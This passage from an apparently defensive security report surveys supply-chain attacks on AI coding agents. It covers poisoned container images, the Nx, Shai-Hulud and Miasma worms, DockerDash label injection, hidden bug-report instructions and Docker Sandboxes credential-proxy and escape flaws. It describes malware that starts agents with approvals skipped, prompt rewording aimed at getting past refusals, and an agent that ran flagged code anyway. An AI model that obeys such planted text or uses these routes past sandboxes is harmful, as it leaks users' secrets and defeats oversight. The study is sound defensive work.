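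This route is still harder than most alternatives. An attacker who can get an agent to download a file could instead try to get it to run a script, which requires no flaw in curl. Old libraries matter most when the agent or its harness is careful, for example if it refuses to run unknown scripts but will open a picture or unpack an archive.

Agents cannot yet reliably tell dangerous flaws from harmless ones. Barsch and colleagues asked eight models to decide, in 54 cases, whether a library endangered an application. Without a second model checking the work, balanced accuracy ranged from 56% to 67%, compared with 50% for random guessing. With four models as judges, the best result rose to 82%. Agents had particular trouble with libraries that had no known flaw, often hedging or reporting a vulnerability that did not exist.

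### Deliberately malicious images

*Understanding the Security Risks of Docker Hub* (Liu, Ji and colleagues, 2020) covers malware, which ChimangoScan did not look for. An image can hold thousands of programs, so the researchers extracted only the program that starts with each container and any others it launches. They submitted these to VirusTotal, a service that runs many antivirus engines, and kept the files that at least five engines flagged. They then ran those files in an isolated container to observe their behavior.

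Of 20,147 images, 17 were malicious, or about 1 in 1,200, and none of those 17 was among the 147 official images. The researchers then checked 132 images from the same repositories or publishers as the malicious ones and found that 25 of them, almost 1 in 5, were also malicious. One malicious image is therefore a strong reason to distrust its publisher's other images.

Two security companies reported larger numbers. Prevasio (2020) ran the 4 million images then on Docker Hub and watched their behaviour. Two years later, Sysdig scanned images from unverified publishers. CNCF, a foundation that supports container software, described the scan in *Researchers at Sysdig find over 1650 malicious containers in public Docker Hub*.

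| Survey | Images | Flagged | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu, Ji and colleagues, first search | 20,147 | 17 malicious | 0.08% |
| Prevasio | 4 million | 6,432 malicious or potentially harmful | 0.16% |
| Sysdig, reported by CNCF | Over 250,000 | 1,652 malicious | About 0.7% |

The definitions differ, and some of Sysdig's cases involved embedded secrets or tools for getting around network blocks. All three put the share below 1%, though a rare image can still reach many people. Liu, Ji and colleagues cite 17 malicious images from 2018 that users had downloaded 5 million times. *Dr. Docker* (2025), a survey of 33,952 images by Shi and colleagues, covers malware as one of five kinds of threat. It relied on a corporate antivirus product, which Kapelinski and colleagues consider an obstacle to repeating the work.

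These searches probably miss some of the images that would be most useful against agents. Liu, Ji and colleagues examined only the programs that run automatically, because people seldom start anything else in a container. An agent with a shell often starts other programs, so their search would have missed an image with a normal start-up program and an altered copy of `git`. The researchers acknowledge that it would also have missed an image that downloads its malware after starting.

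Antivirus engines can also miss known malware in compressed files. Marin and colleagues hid known malware in serverless components and compressed the components in eight formats. Far fewer engines flagged the 7z and tar.zst files, and some of these files fell below the usual threshold of five engines.

The image's page on Docker Hub can be dangerous too. It often includes a command for starting the container, and some command options give the container access to the host's files or full control of the host. Liu, Ji and colleagues counted 81,294 risky options in the descriptions of 86,204 repositories. They also surveyed 106 colleagues, classmates and other users, and nearly 90% said they ran the suggested commands without checking them. Docker (2024) announced the removal of millions of repositories that contained no image, only text with malicious links. A person had to find such a page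 and click a link to be at risk, and an agent searching Docker Hub for an image could come across the same text.

### Leaked passwords and keys

Publishers sometimes leave their own credentials in an image. ChimangoScan's secret detector, TruffleHog, flagged possible secrets in 76.9% of images. Kapelinski and colleagues checked a random sample of 1,100 detections by hand and found three plausible credentials. The other 1,097 (99.7%) were mostly package checksums and operating-system data, along with test keys and examples from documentation.

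The remaining 0.3%, or three in 1,100, would still imply about 13,000 plausible credentials among TruffleHog's 4.9 million detections. Because the sample is small, the true figure could be between about 5,000 and 39,000, and some would be copies of the same secret.

*Secrets Revealed in Container Images*, by Dahlmanns, Sander and colleagues (2023), is the strongest survey for counting real secrets. They searched 337,171 images from Docker Hub and from privately run registries that were open to the internet. They discarded keys that didn't parse, known test keys, files in typical library folders and strings with obvious placeholders. This left 52,107 private keys and 3,158 secrets for online services, in 8.5% of the images. For ethical reasons, they did not try to log in with the service secrets, so some may not have worked. They did check the private keys against the public internet, and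 found 275,269 servers using one of the leaked keys to prove their identity. More recently, eSecurity Planet's *Flare Finds 10,000 Docker Hub Images Exposing Sensitive Secrets* described more than 10,000 images with leaked credentials, some of which worked.

A leaked secret mainly endangers the publisher, but it can also harm users. If an image includes a key for a storage service, a program in the container may use that key without prompting the user and save the agent's files to someone else's account. If the user's server uses a private key that came with the image, anyone else who has the image can impersonate that server.

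In the same survey, Dahlmanns and colleagues found 8,076 private registries that anyone could read from. Such registry software also accepts uploads from anyone by default, so an attacker could probably have poisoned images more directly, by replacing them in many of these registries. The researchers did not test this.

### Look-alike names

A full image name, such as `example.com/alice/linux`, gives the registry, the publisher's username and the image. Liu, Gao and colleagues (2022) point out in *Exploring the Unchartered Space of Container Registry Typosquatting* that a typo in the last part is fairly harmless, because everything under `alice` belongs to Alice. An attacker therefore needs the user to mistype the username or the registry.

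Researchers found 75,312 pairs of Docker Hub usernames that differed by a single edit, such as one missing or swapped character. In 16,660 of those pairs, both users had an image of the same name. Most such pairs are probably innocent, so the researchers also ran an experiment. They chose 10 popular publishers, registered 100 misspelled versions of their usernames and uploaded 4,787 harmless images under the same image names as the originals. Over 210 days, the images received 40,009 pulls. Docker Hub removed the look-alikes of only one publisher, on day 105.

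Automated crawlers might account for some of these downloads, so the researchers set up a comparison group of 40 images whose usernames were random or at least three edits away from the real ones. After 100 days, these averaged about half a pull each, while the close misspellings had averaged 3.57. The difference suggests that most pulls of the misspelled images came from typing errors. How many people made these errors is unclear, because one person or script can pull an image repeatedly, and one image received 278 pulls in a single day.

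Attackers can use the same trick on a registry's address. The package-hosting company Cloudsmith described a live registry at `ghrc.io`, which swaps two letters in GitHub's `ghcr.io`.

Among serverless components on Docker Hub, Marin and colleagues found 191 pairs of image names one edit apart but only one such pair of usernames. Pulling an image normally requires the username as well, so the 191 pairs exaggerate the danger from typing errors. They matter more if someone searches by keyword and picks from the results, as an agent might. Marin and colleagues also warn that a misspelled name in a configuration file can bring in the wrong image with no review. In an agent's setup file, such a misspelling can download the wrong image each time a sandbox starts without a local copy.

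### Which of these images agents use

None of these surveys recorded whether an agent pulled an image. Docker Hub's public counts combine pulls by people, build servers and agents, and Docker (2025) reports a total of over 20 billion a month. If agents choose base images as everyone else does, most of them depend on a few hundred repositories, which would make correlated failures likely. But agents may choose differently, and many run in images that their provider chose. ChimangoScan also covered only Docker Hub, not GitHub's or other registries, and examined only one recent version of each image.

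A survey of published images can't count flaws in the packages that a setup script or the agent installs later. It may count flaws that the setup script removes by updating the system.

The largest gap in the surveys is that they did not search for text addressed to an AI agent, although researchers have begun to search agent skills for it. An image with a malicious instruction file and fully updated software could be among the 3.7% of images in which the scanners found no known vulnerability.

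## Incident reports: compromised images and packages

A registry survey is a snapshot, so it will usually miss an image that was malicious for only half an hour. Incident reports cover these short attacks, and the better ones explain how the attacker got in and what they took. Most known victims are ordinary developers and build servers, so each case also raises the question of whether an agent was the victim, the attacker's tool or just present.

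These methods are older than coding agents. In December 2022, an attacker uploaded a package called torchtriton to PyPI. Nightly test builds of the machine-learning library PyTorch required a package of the same name from PyTorch's own index, but pip installed the one from PyPI instead. Getting an installer to take the wrong package of the same name is called dependency confusion. For about five days, people who installed a nightly build with pip on Linux received the attacker's package, which sent files such as SSH keys off the machine once a program loaded it. No agent was involved, but an agent running the same command would have installed the same package.

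### KICS on Docker Hub, April 2026

KICS is a free scanner that checks the configuration files of cloud systems for unsafe settings. The security company Checkmarx publishes it as an image on Docker Hub, where it had more than five million pulls, according to Sophos, another security company.

In March 2026, a group called TeamPCP compromised the scanner Trivy, one of the tools in the ChimangoScan survey, in an attack that could harvest credentials from Trivy's users. Checkmarx (2026) traces the intrusion into its own GitHub repositories to that attack and dates it to 19 March. It found malicious releases on 23 March, removed them and began replacing its credentials, but it missed some. On 22 April, the attackers used cached credentials to publish their own KICS images on Docker Hub. Sophos wrote at the time that it had no intelligence linking the two attacks, but Checkmarx's later investigation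 linked them.

Docker's *Trivy, KICS, and the shape of supply chain attacks so far* (2026) lists five existing tags, including `latest`, that the attackers moved to malicious images, and two that they created for version 2.1.21, which KICS had never released. Checkmarx says that the attackers did not override known safe versions, which is true only in the sense that the old images still existed unchanged. Anyone who had pinned an old image's digest was safe, but a user who requested `v2.1.20` by its tag while the tag was compromised got the attackers' image.

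The altered KICS program still scanned files, but it also encrypted the results and sent them to the attackers' server. KICS reads files that describe whole cloud systems, so its output often contains passwords and details of the internal network.

According to Checkmarx, the malicious images were on Docker Hub for 28 minutes, from 12:31 to 12:59 UTC. Some retellings give 83 minutes, including the conference session WeAreDevelopers' *How Docker caught a supply chain attack in 83 minutes* (2026). In Checkmarx's timeline, 83 minutes is how long a malicious component for GitHub Actions, GitHub's service for running automated jobs, stayed up later that day. Wiz (2026), a cloud-security company, says the images were removed much later, at about 18:20. Checkmarx's figure is the most precise, and it roughly fits Docker's statement that a review began within about half an hour of the upload. In the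 earlier illustration of a moved tag, a 28-minute window would cut the developer's risk from 5.8% to 1.9%, and the company would start about 93 poisoned sandboxes instead of 277.

Docker's monitoring detected the attack. A new image had appeared with no matching release in the KICS source repository, and its build record pointed to a different repository, created the day before.

The images were the shortest-lived part of the campaign. Malicious versions of Checkmarx's extensions for the VS Code editor stayed on Microsoft's marketplace for nearly five hours and on the Open VSX marketplace for more than eight. In May, the attackers used access they still had from March to publish a malicious plugin for the build server Jenkins, and the plugin stayed up for 31 hours.

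Neither Checkmarx nor Docker reports that an AI agent was a victim of the attack or was used to carry it out. An agent or a person running the poisoned scanner would have received a normal report and had no reason to be suspicious.

### Nx, August 2025

Nx is a build tool for JavaScript projects. The attack on it, known as s1ngularity, is the best-documented case in which malware used agents.

The text of Nx's own advisory, which the vulnerability database CIRCL's *MAL-2025-41440* (2025) reproduces, gives the way in step by step:

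1. On 21 August, the Nx team added an automated job, or workflow, to GitHub Actions that checked the title of each proposed change. The job pasted the title into a shell command, so a title that contained a command would run.
2. Someone pointed out the flaw on X that evening. The team removed the workflow from its main branch the next day, but copies remained on older branches.
3. On 24 August, an attacker proposed a change, apparently to one of those older branches, with a command in the title. The job had permission to write to the repository.
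4. The attacker used that permission to start the team's publishing workflow with altered code, which sent out the token for publishing to npm.

Two days later, the attacker used the token to publish 19 malicious versions of eight Nx packages. The older versions did not change, but anyone who installed the latest `nx` got a malicious one. Some victims had no project that used Nx. The Nx extension for VS Code installed the latest `nx` to check its version number, so opening the editor was enough to install the malicious package.

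An install script in the packages collected environment variables and tokens for GitHub and npm. It then looked for three command-line agents, Claude, Gemini and Amazon Q, and started any it found with options that skip approval requests. It prompted the agent to search the disk and list files that might be of interest, such as cryptocurrency wallets or configuration files. The script then posted what it had gathered to a new public repository in the victim's GitHub account. In a second phase, according to Wiz's *s1ngularity's Aftermath*, the attacker used leaked tokens to make public more than 6,700 private repositories from at least 480 accounts.

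In *S1ngularity*, Nx's account of what went wrong, Strumpflohner says the packages were live for four hours. According to the advisory's timeline, npm removed most of them after 4 hours and 12 minutes. Two lesser packages stayed up for nearly 12 hours.

The two documents also differ on how Nx discovered the attack. Strumpflohner attributes the discovery to the packages' lack of provenance (a signed record of how each was built and from what source). In the advisory's timeline, users reported the problem on GitHub at 8:30 PM, two hours after the first release, and a team member noticed almost an hour and a half later. The missing record probably helped the team work out afterwards that the packages had not come from its own build system.

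### How much the agents found

Wiz collected the leaked data of more than a thousand victims and measured what the agents had contributed. About half of the victims had at least one of the three tools installed, most often Claude. After that, several things went wrong for the attacker:

- Some installations did not work, because the user had run out of credit, for example, or had never accepted the option that skips approvals.
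- Claude refused in almost a quarter of cases. Gemini refused less often.
- Gemini's default settings confined it to the working directory in almost a quarter of its runs.
- Many searches covered only the directory of Nx itself and returned the same 14 or 15 harmless files.

The agents' search led to stolen data in under a quarter of cases. The 20,000 files that leaked this way contained fewer than 100 distinct working secrets, mostly keys for AI services and cloud platforms. The whole attack leaked more than 2,000 such secrets, so the agents' share was below 5%. Most of the others came from the ordinary part of the script, which read environment variables and known tokens.

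The attacker rewrote the prompt during the two hours when the releases came out. One version described the agent as an authorised penetration tester, someone hired by a system's owner to attack it. Wiz found that this wording led to refusals, presumably the opposite of what the attacker intended.

These figures come from 2025 models. A current agent would search better but might also refuse more often, so the figures could now be higher or lower. The lesson about the working-directory limit is more durable, because the limit stopped the search however the model interpreted the prompt. A container with nothing else in it would have done the same.

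### Mini Shai-Hulud, May 2026

The original Shai-Hulud, a worm (malware that spreads by itself), appeared on npm in September 2025. It stole a developer's publishing token, found every package the token could change, added itself to them and republished them (Akamai, 2026). Each new victim who also published packages gave the worm more to infect.

On 11 May 2026, TeamPCP released a version it called Mini Shai-Hulud. Its first target was TanStack, a group of open-source libraries for web development. The attack did not begin with a stolen credential. According to InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026), it combined three weaknesses. A workflow ran code from an outsider's proposed change with too much privilege. That code could leave altered files in a cache that the release workflow also used. When the release workflow ran, the attacker's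 code took a publishing token from it.

No agent took part in this, but it is a real case of the leftover-state problem from the threat analysis.

The attackers published 84 malicious versions across 42 packages within six minutes. Unit 42 (2026), the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, calls these the first malicious npm packages with valid provenance. The project's real release system had produced them, so they would have passed a signature check. Walton (2026) reports in *Mini Shai Hulud* that the campaign later spread to more than 170 packages on npm and PyPI, including some from Mistral AI.

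The code stole credentials for cloud services, GitHub and other systems. It also planted hooks in Claude Code and VS Code so that it would start again after a reboot. A hook is a command that a program runs automatically at a set moment, such as the start of a session. The harness runs it, so the model cannot refuse. The code used the agent as a place to hide and did not need it for the theft. Discarding the container removes such a hook, unless a saved snapshot includes it or the agent has pushed it to GitHub with the project folder.

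An outside researcher noticed the compromised TanStack packages within 20 to 26 minutes, according to Rescana's *TanStack npm Supply Chain Attack* (2026). The maintainers marked them as unsafe within the hour, but they stayed downloadable until later that evening because npm's rules restrict withdrawing packages that others depend on. In its review, quoted by the blog devtake, TanStack admits, "No internal alerting. We learned about the compromise from a third party."

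The worm's source code became public on 12 May. Copies soon followed, which makes it harder to tell who was behind any later wave.

### Miasma, June 2026

Miasma, a relative of Shai-Hulud, attacked in two ways at once. On npm, it published more than 286 malicious versions across 57 packages in under two hours. Likhith (2026) explains in *Miasma npm Supply Chain Attack* that it avoided the usual install scripts, which many security tools check, and instead used `binding.gyp`, a build file that can also make npm run code during installation. The most downloaded package it compromised was a software kit for the voice-AI company Vapi, with more than 408,000 downloads a month.

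The other attack matters more for agents because it skipped the package registry. The worm used stolen access to push changes directly into GitHub projects. SafeDep's *Miasma Worm Targets AI Coding Agents via GitHub Repos* (2026) describes one such change, which was labeled a dependency update but added no dependencies. Instead, it added a 4.3-megabyte file and set it to run automatically through five developer tools, including Claude Code.

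Cloning one of these projects would have brought the worm into the container even if the developer had started from a clean image pinned by digest. Opening the project with one of the five tools could then start the worm. If the trigger in Claude Code was a hook, as in the May worm, the model's ability to spot malicious text would not have stopped it.

Ionut-Cristian Florescu, the owner of that project, describes in *The Bot That Never Was* (Florescu, 2026) how the worm hit five of his repositories within 49 seconds, with changes that appeared to come from GitHub's own automation account. GitHub then suspended him for about four days, during which he could not remove the malware.

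Many smaller projects stayed infected longer. SafeDep's *Miasma Worm* reports that most of the infected repositories were still infected when SafeDep scanned them again. Almost all of those that had recovered had a security team. The rest included a Nigerian bank's website and university students' coursework. The duration of the attack has to be measured separately for npm packages and repositories, because a registry can withdraw a package for everyone, but a poisoned project stays poisoned until its owner or GitHub acts.

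The widely repeated count of 73 disabled Microsoft repositories is doubtful. Dataminr (2026) gives that figure and holds Miasma responsible, but The CyberSec Guru's *Miasma Worm Weaponizes AI Coding Agents* (2026) attributes only 49 of the 73 to Microsoft. GitHub disabled all 73 within 105 seconds as a precaution, so neither figure is a count of infected repositories.

On 9 June, someone published what they said was Miasma's complete code. It targets 15 coding agents, according to Dataminr.

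### New waves, and Actions that came back

Shai-Hulud returned on 4 August 2026, starting with `keyv`, a small library for storing data. The last known malicious package appeared almost 15 hours later. GitGuardian (2026) counts more than 800 affected packages, and Sonatype's *Mini Shai-Hulud npm Attack* (2026) counts 2,225 versions. The two figures are compatible because a package can have several infected versions.

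A week before this wave, *Disrupting supply chain attacks on npm and GitHub Actions* (Ose and Steindler, 2026) described the changes that GitHub had made to stop such attacks. The wave does not show that those changes failed. The August worm ran through an install script, which npm 12 no longer runs by default, so it should have worked only where people used an older npm or had allowed the script, as many people evidently did.

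Developers can add ready-made components called Actions to their GitHub workflows, usually requesting them by tag. Mini Shai-Hulud had compromised two Actions, which then went offline. In September, both became available again with the malicious tags still in place, as Zanki (2026) reported on 24 September in *Re-Enabled GitHub Actions Expose Thousands of Repositories to Mini Shai-Hulud*. A workflow that had failed harmlessly while the Action was missing could now run the attacker's code, even if nobody had changed the workflow.

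About 15,000 repositories depend on issues-helper, one of the two, according to Antipov (2026), in *Отключённые GitHub Actions ожили с вредоносными тегами и снова начали красть секреты*. All of these were exposed, but fewer would have run the malicious version and lost secrets, since some workflows run rarely and others pin an exact version. The code ran on build machines and did not need an AI agent.

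### Where an agent made a difference

| Case | Part that an agent played | Difference it made |
|---|---|---|
| torchtriton | None | None |
| KICS | None reported | None known |
| Nx | The malware's search tool | Small: under 5% of the leaked secrets |
| Mini Shai-Hulud | Its harness restarted the malware | A longer foothold; theft and spread worked without it |
| Miasma on npm | None needed | None known |
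| Miasma in repositories | Its harness was one of several triggers | Opening a project could start the malware; nobody has counted how often it did |
| Re-enabled Actions | None reported | None known |

Real malware does look for agents, as the threat analysis predicted it would if agents were useful to attackers. The list of targets has grown from three agents in the Nx attack to 15 in Miasma's published code. Attackers clearly expect agents to be useful, but only the Nx attack has a measured result, and in that attack the ordinary code was far more productive than the agents.

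The sceptic's position is also fairly sound on how attackers get in. The attacks from 2025 and 2026 all relied on stolen tokens, moved tags or careless workflows, and each would have worked without agents. Agents change what happens after the code arrives. A harness that runs commands from a project's settings gives malware one more way to start, much as editors and build tools already did.

None of these accounts identifies an agent that chose a bad package by itself or obeyed text planted in an image. Nx's advisory lists AI agents among the less obvious ways someone could have installed its packages, but it gives no count of such installs. The leaked data would not have distinguished an agent that ran `npm install` on the evening of 26 August 2025 from the developer whose credentials it was using.

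In another incident, in July 2026, agents under evaluation at OpenAI reached outside systems through a flaw in a shared package cache, without an attacker targeting or using them.

### What the case reports leave out

Incident reports give the number of victims but seldom the number of people who could have become victims. Docker says it notified "the small number of users" whose pulls of the malicious KICS images it could see, but does not give the number. Its records would also not include anyone who got the image from a company's internal copy. Checkmarx points out that it cannot inspect the customers' machines on which the malicious code ran.

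For Nx, a rough calculation is possible. Strumpflohner gives about 6 million installs a week, and the main packages were live for 4.2 hours:

6,000,000 × 4.2 / 168 hours ≈ 150,000 installs

Wiz knows of about 1,700 users whose secrets leaked, equal to about 1% of the 150,000 installs. But the chance that a given install led to a theft could be well above or below 1%. Many of the installs would have requested an older, safe version, and one build server can account for hundreds of them. The malware also uploaded its findings only if it could use the victim's GitHub command-line tool, so an unknown number of people ran it without leaving any public trace.

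In November 2026, *New Supply Chain Attack Compromises Tens of Thousands of GitHub Repos* (Poireault, 2026) reported that a malicious workflow had affected tens of thousands of repositories, including some of Uber's. Such large totals have the same weakness, because they don't show how many of the repositories had anything worth stealing.

Several of the known attacks were easy to notice. The Nx malware published the data it stole under a recognisable name, and TanStack's attackers released 84 versions in six minutes. If an image from an unmonitored publisher leaked one company's keys once a month, it would be much less likely to appear in a report. The short exposure times may therefore make detection look faster than it is, because they leave out attacks that nobody has found.

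Attacks on agents may be especially hard to detect. If a sentence in an image persuades an agent to install an outdated library, the logs show what looks like an ordinary installation, whereas malware that steals a token may lead to an unfamiliar login that the owner can notice.

Most of the detailed accounts come from companies with something to sell. Docker's report on KICS recommends Docker's own hardened images, and Wiz mentions its detection products. This doesn't make their technical findings wrong, and Wiz's are more credible because they undercut the claim that made the Nx attack famous. Kurmi (2025), in *s1ngularity*, had called it the first documented case of malware using AI command-line tools for theft, but Wiz showed that the tools had contributed little. The affected companies have a reason to play down the damage, as in Checkmarx's assurance about safe versions, so their statements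 are most useful for times and file names, which outsiders can check.

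## Security tests of the platforms on which agents run

Security researchers have also attacked agent platforms directly. A successful test proves that an attack is possible, but not that criminals use it. These tests also don't provide a success rate, because researchers seldom publish failed attempts. Their reports usually explain which design decision made the attack possible, which many incident reports can't do.

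### DockerDash: an instruction in an image's label

An image's publisher can attach labels to it, short pieces of text such as a version number or a description. Docker's AI assistant, Ask Gordon, reads these labels when a user asks about an image. The security company Noma found that the assistant could also follow instructions in them. Noma named the flaw DockerDash and disclosed it in February 2026.

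Ask Gordon acts through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting a language model to tools. A program called the MCP gateway passes the assistant's requests to the tools. The Hacker News, a security news site, describes the attack in steps:

1. The attacker publishes an image with an instruction in one of its labels.
2. A user asks Ask Gordon about the image.
3. The assistant reads the labels and takes the instruction as part of its task.
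4. It sends a request to the gateway, which assumes that the request is legitimate.
5. A tool carries out the request with the user's Docker permissions.

The attack works without anyone starting a container from the image, so isolating the container would not help. Even a careful user who asks the assistant about an unfamiliar image before running it triggers the attack.

The same label worked on the assistant in both products, but the effects depended on the assistant's permissions. On the command line and in cloud systems, the attacker could run commands. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *DockerDash Exposes AI Supply Chain Weakness In Docker's Ask Gordon*, the assistant had read-only access in the desktop product, so the attacker could only steal information, including details of the user's containers, installed tools, shared folders and network.

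Docker fixed both versions of the attack in Docker Desktop 4.50.0, released in November 2025. Ask Gordon now requires the user's confirmation before it runs any MCP tool, according to SecurityWeek's *DockerDash Flaw in Docker AI Assistant Leads to RCE, Data Theft*. It also blocks one way of sending data out, which SecurityWeek calls "image tag injection", probably meaning web images whose addresses carry stolen data rather than the tags of container images. The same release fixed a similar flaw found by another company, Pillar Security. In that case, harmful text on Docker Hub could make the assistant leak private build logs and chat history, as Hackread's *Docker Fixes ‘Ask Gordon’ AI Flaw That Enabled Metadata-Based Attacks* reports.

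The confirmation step leaves the user to recognise a bad request and doesn't help the assistant tell a description from an instruction. Customers had little chance to learn about the flaw from Docker's list of security announcements, which as of August 2026 had entries for versions 4.49.0 and 4.54.0 but none for 4.50.0.

### Penetration tests of two commercial platforms

In a penetration test, a system's owner allows specialists to attack it. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues, 2026) describes two such tests that IBM Research carried out in 2025 on unnamed commercial agent products.

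One product was an assistant that diagnosed bugs reported on GitHub and proposed fixes. The testers played an outsider who could only read a project and post bug reports. They hid instructions in a report where GitHub's normal view didn't show them, but the assistant read the raw text. When the project's owner asked it to handle the report, it followed the instructions. The assistant could run only a short list of approved commands, but some of those can start other programs, which gave the testers control of the container.

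The other product let customers build their own agents, with tools written in Python. The product was meant to run customers' code, so the testers wanted to know what that code could reach. When they asked for code that would connect the container to their own server, the model flagged it as potentially unsafe but ran it anyway. The tool builder also had a debugging feature that ran code without going through the model.

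For poisoned images, what the testers found inside the containers matters more than how they got there, because code planted in an image starts out inside:

- The agent builder placed no limits on outbound traffic, and the GitHub assistant's container also let the testers connect to their own server. Malicious code in either could have sent out whatever it found.
- The GitHub assistant's container could reach cloud storage that held copies of other customers' projects.
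- The agent builder's storage persisted from one container instance to another, even when the instances ran at different times. A user could therefore find files from earlier runs.
- The agent builder's container also held certificates and the addresses of internal services, which could help an attacker go further.

The persistent storage only partly confirms the threat analysis's prediction about leftover state, because the prediction concerned well-isolated containers and these were poorly isolated. Eykholt and colleagues also describe leaks between users only as a risk. Still, a poisoned image that ran once on such a platform could leave a file for a later session, even if that session started from a clean image.

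The GitHub assistant's team held that users who asked the agent to review a report were "consenting to any and all actions performed by the agent". But users can't meaningfully consent to instructions they can't see, which is also a reason to doubt Docker's confirmation step. The developers of the tested platforms had also relied on cloud systems that already hosted ordinary applications. The monitoring on those systems didn't flag the attack, because the commands came from a trusted internal service.

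Two products are too few to show how common these weaknesses are, and both may have improved since 2025. The testers also had the GitHub assistant's source code, though they think a determined outsider could have worked out the same things without it. They recommend that researchers supply ready-made, hardened sandboxes so that developers don't have to become experts in securing agents.

### The isolation now on offer

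Docker Sandboxes, a product of this kind, runs each agent in a small virtual machine, or microVM, on the user's computer or in the cloud. Containers share their host's kernel, the core of the operating system, so a kernel flaw can let code in a container reach the host. Each microVM has its own kernel, and a program called a hypervisor separates it from the host. The agent has full administrator rights inside the microVM because, according to Docker's *Isolation layers*, the barrier is the hypervisor rather than the permissions within the machine.

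A sealed machine would be useless for most work, since the agent needs a project, a network and credentials. Docker supplies these through controlled connections:

| Protection | What it blocks | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Separate kernel | Direct access to the host's files and processes | Everything inside the virtual machine |
| Network allowlist | Connections to unlisted destinations | Sending data to any listed destination |
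| Private copy of the project | Changes to the user's own copy | Reading every file in the project folder |
| Credential proxy | Reading the real key | Using the key |

Docker warns that its default allowlist includes broad wildcards such as `*.googleapis.com`, which covers many services besides AI. An attacker can open an account with some of these services and receive stolen data there. The University of Cambridge's *Docker sandboxes for agentic AI* advises developers to start by denying access and then widen it deliberately.

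Throwaway workspaces are optional, and by default `sbx run` gives the agent read and write access to the user's real project folder. Malicious code can then change files that run later on the user's machine, such as editor tasks and Git hooks. Docker recommends treating the changed files like a contribution from an untrusted contributor. In "clone mode", the agent works on a private copy and the user decides which changes to bring back, but the agent can still read the original folder, including password files that Git ignores. Installed packages and other changes to the sandbox persist across restarts until the user deletes the sandbox.

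The credential proxy does the same job as the one in Anthropic's cloud sessions, but for local sandboxes it runs on the user's computer. Docker's *Credentials* explains that programs in the sandbox send requests with a placeholder, which the proxy replaces with the user's stored key.

These protections have exceptions. By default, any program in the sandbox can use the user's SSH agent, which holds login keys, to sign data. Sandboxes can also share a folder of agent skills on the host, and a sandbox with write access can change the instructions that agents in other sandboxes read. Docker's overview lists this folder's default access as read-only in one place and read-write in another. According to Docker, signing in from inside an agent in the cloud version can leave credentials in files that a saved snapshot includes.

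A poisoned image can do a lot within these limits. Users can replace Docker's standard image with any other that works with the chosen agent. For Claude, the image must already have Claude Code installed. Whoever publishes the image can therefore supply an altered harness, whose approval prompts would offer no protection. The network and credential controls would still work, because they run on the host, where the image can't change them.

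### Flaws in the connections to the host

stack.watch's *Docker Sandboxes*, a list of published vulnerabilities, had 12 entries for 2026 by mid-November. None describes a program breaking the separation of memory or processes between the virtual machine and its host. Most concern the connections that Docker had opened on purpose.

In June, Docker disclosed that the network allowlist did not cover DNS lookups, which turn a domain name into a numerical address. OSV's *CVE-2026-12039* (2026) describes how code in the sandbox could send out data by hiding it in the names it looked up under an attacker's domain, since whoever runs a domain receives those names. In May, a post on Docker's blog had said that a request that can't go through the proxy doesn't leave the sandbox.

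Docker gave a September flaw in macOS file sharing a critical rating of 9.4 out of 10. Code in the sandbox could replace a folder in the shared project with a link to somewhere else, and the host would follow it. The code could then read or change any files that the user's account could. The Hacker News' *Critical Docker Sandboxes Flaw Lets Malicious Guest Code Read and Modify macOS* (2026) notes that Docker had promised in its documentation since March that the sandbox would not follow links leading out of the project. The same release fixed a flaw in how the host connected to local services. The host checked that a path was inside the project before using it to connect, but an attacker could change where the path led between the two steps. Docker reported no attacks that used either flaw.

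Another flaw, fixed in version 0.50.0, required no link. A sandbox that could write to the project's Git settings could add a setting that made Git start a program, and Git on the host might later run that program outside the sandbox.

Most of these flaws are useful only to an attacker who already has code in the sandbox. Getting code there is an obstacle for an outsider but not for someone who published the image. A vendor that looks for flaws and publishes them will have a longer list than one that doesn't, so Docker's twelve entries don't mean its product is worse than its rivals.

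### A kit that changed after approval

An agent kit packages software and configuration for a sandbox. In Docker's version 2 format, a kit can name a container image, run installation commands as root, add instructions for the agent and list the network destinations and credentials it needs. A kit can therefore bring in a stranger's image and request network access and credentials for it. Docker limits kit downloads to Docker Hub by default, but anyone can publish there. Dupuis's *Docker Sandbox Kit Spec* describes version 3, which packages a kit as an ordinary container image.

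The kit also specifies which service's key the credential proxy should use and which domains should receive it. Because the kit's author chooses where the user's key is sent, the user's approval is the main safeguard. Version 0.43.0 of Docker Sandboxes, released on 15 September 2026, began recording the service name and accepted domains with each approval.

Peyton Kennedy, a researcher at the security company Endor Labs, found that the proxy never checked the recorded domains. Endor Labs' *CVE-2026-136998* made the flaw public on 30 November, the day Docker fixed it. Let A be the domains that the user approved for a service, K the domains that the kit's current version lists, and d the destination of a request. The rule should have been:

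send the key only if d ∈ A

The proxy instead applied this one:

send the key if the user has ever approved the service and d ∈ K

The kit's author controls K and can change it with an update. Kennedy tested this with a dummy key and a server on his own machine, according to The Hacker News' *Docker Sandboxes Flaw Lets Malicious AI Agent Kit Updates Steal Developers' API* (2026):

1. He approved a kit that listed Anthropic's API as the only destination for the key.
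2. He replaced the kit, under the same name, with a version that listed his test server.
3. He created a new sandbox from it. No prompt appeared, and the proxy sent the dummy key to the test server unencrypted.

The approval remained even after he deleted the sandbox. He also found that a new version of the kit could add its own server to the network allowlist without a prompt, so a single update could defeat both protections. The log showed an allowed connection but not that the proxy had added a key to it. Docker's promise that the real key never enters the sandbox remained literally true, because the proxy sent the key to the attacker's server from the host.

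The attack doesn't need to fool a model, and someone who carefully reviewed the kit on the first day would have found nothing wrong. It resembles moving an image tag to a different image, and pinning the kit would have blocked it too.

*请升级：Docker沙箱曝泄密漏洞，影响OpenAI、GitHub等AI服务* (IT之家, 2026) reports that thirteen services, including OpenAI, GitHub, Google and Mistral, share the faulty code. Kennedy tested only Anthropic's, but the other twelve are very likely affected too. Stored keys are available to every sandbox on a machine by default, so an attacker would get the same key that the user's other projects rely on. A stolen GitHub token would often let the attacker change the victim's repositories.

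Kennedy and Docker scored the flaw differently under CVSS, the standard 10-point scale for severity:

| Who scored it | Version of CVSS | Score | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kennedy, at first | 3.1 | 9.3 | Critical |
| Kennedy, corrected | 3.1 | 8.2 | High |
| Kennedy | 4.0 | 6.9 | Medium |
| Docker | 4.0 | 5.6 | Medium |

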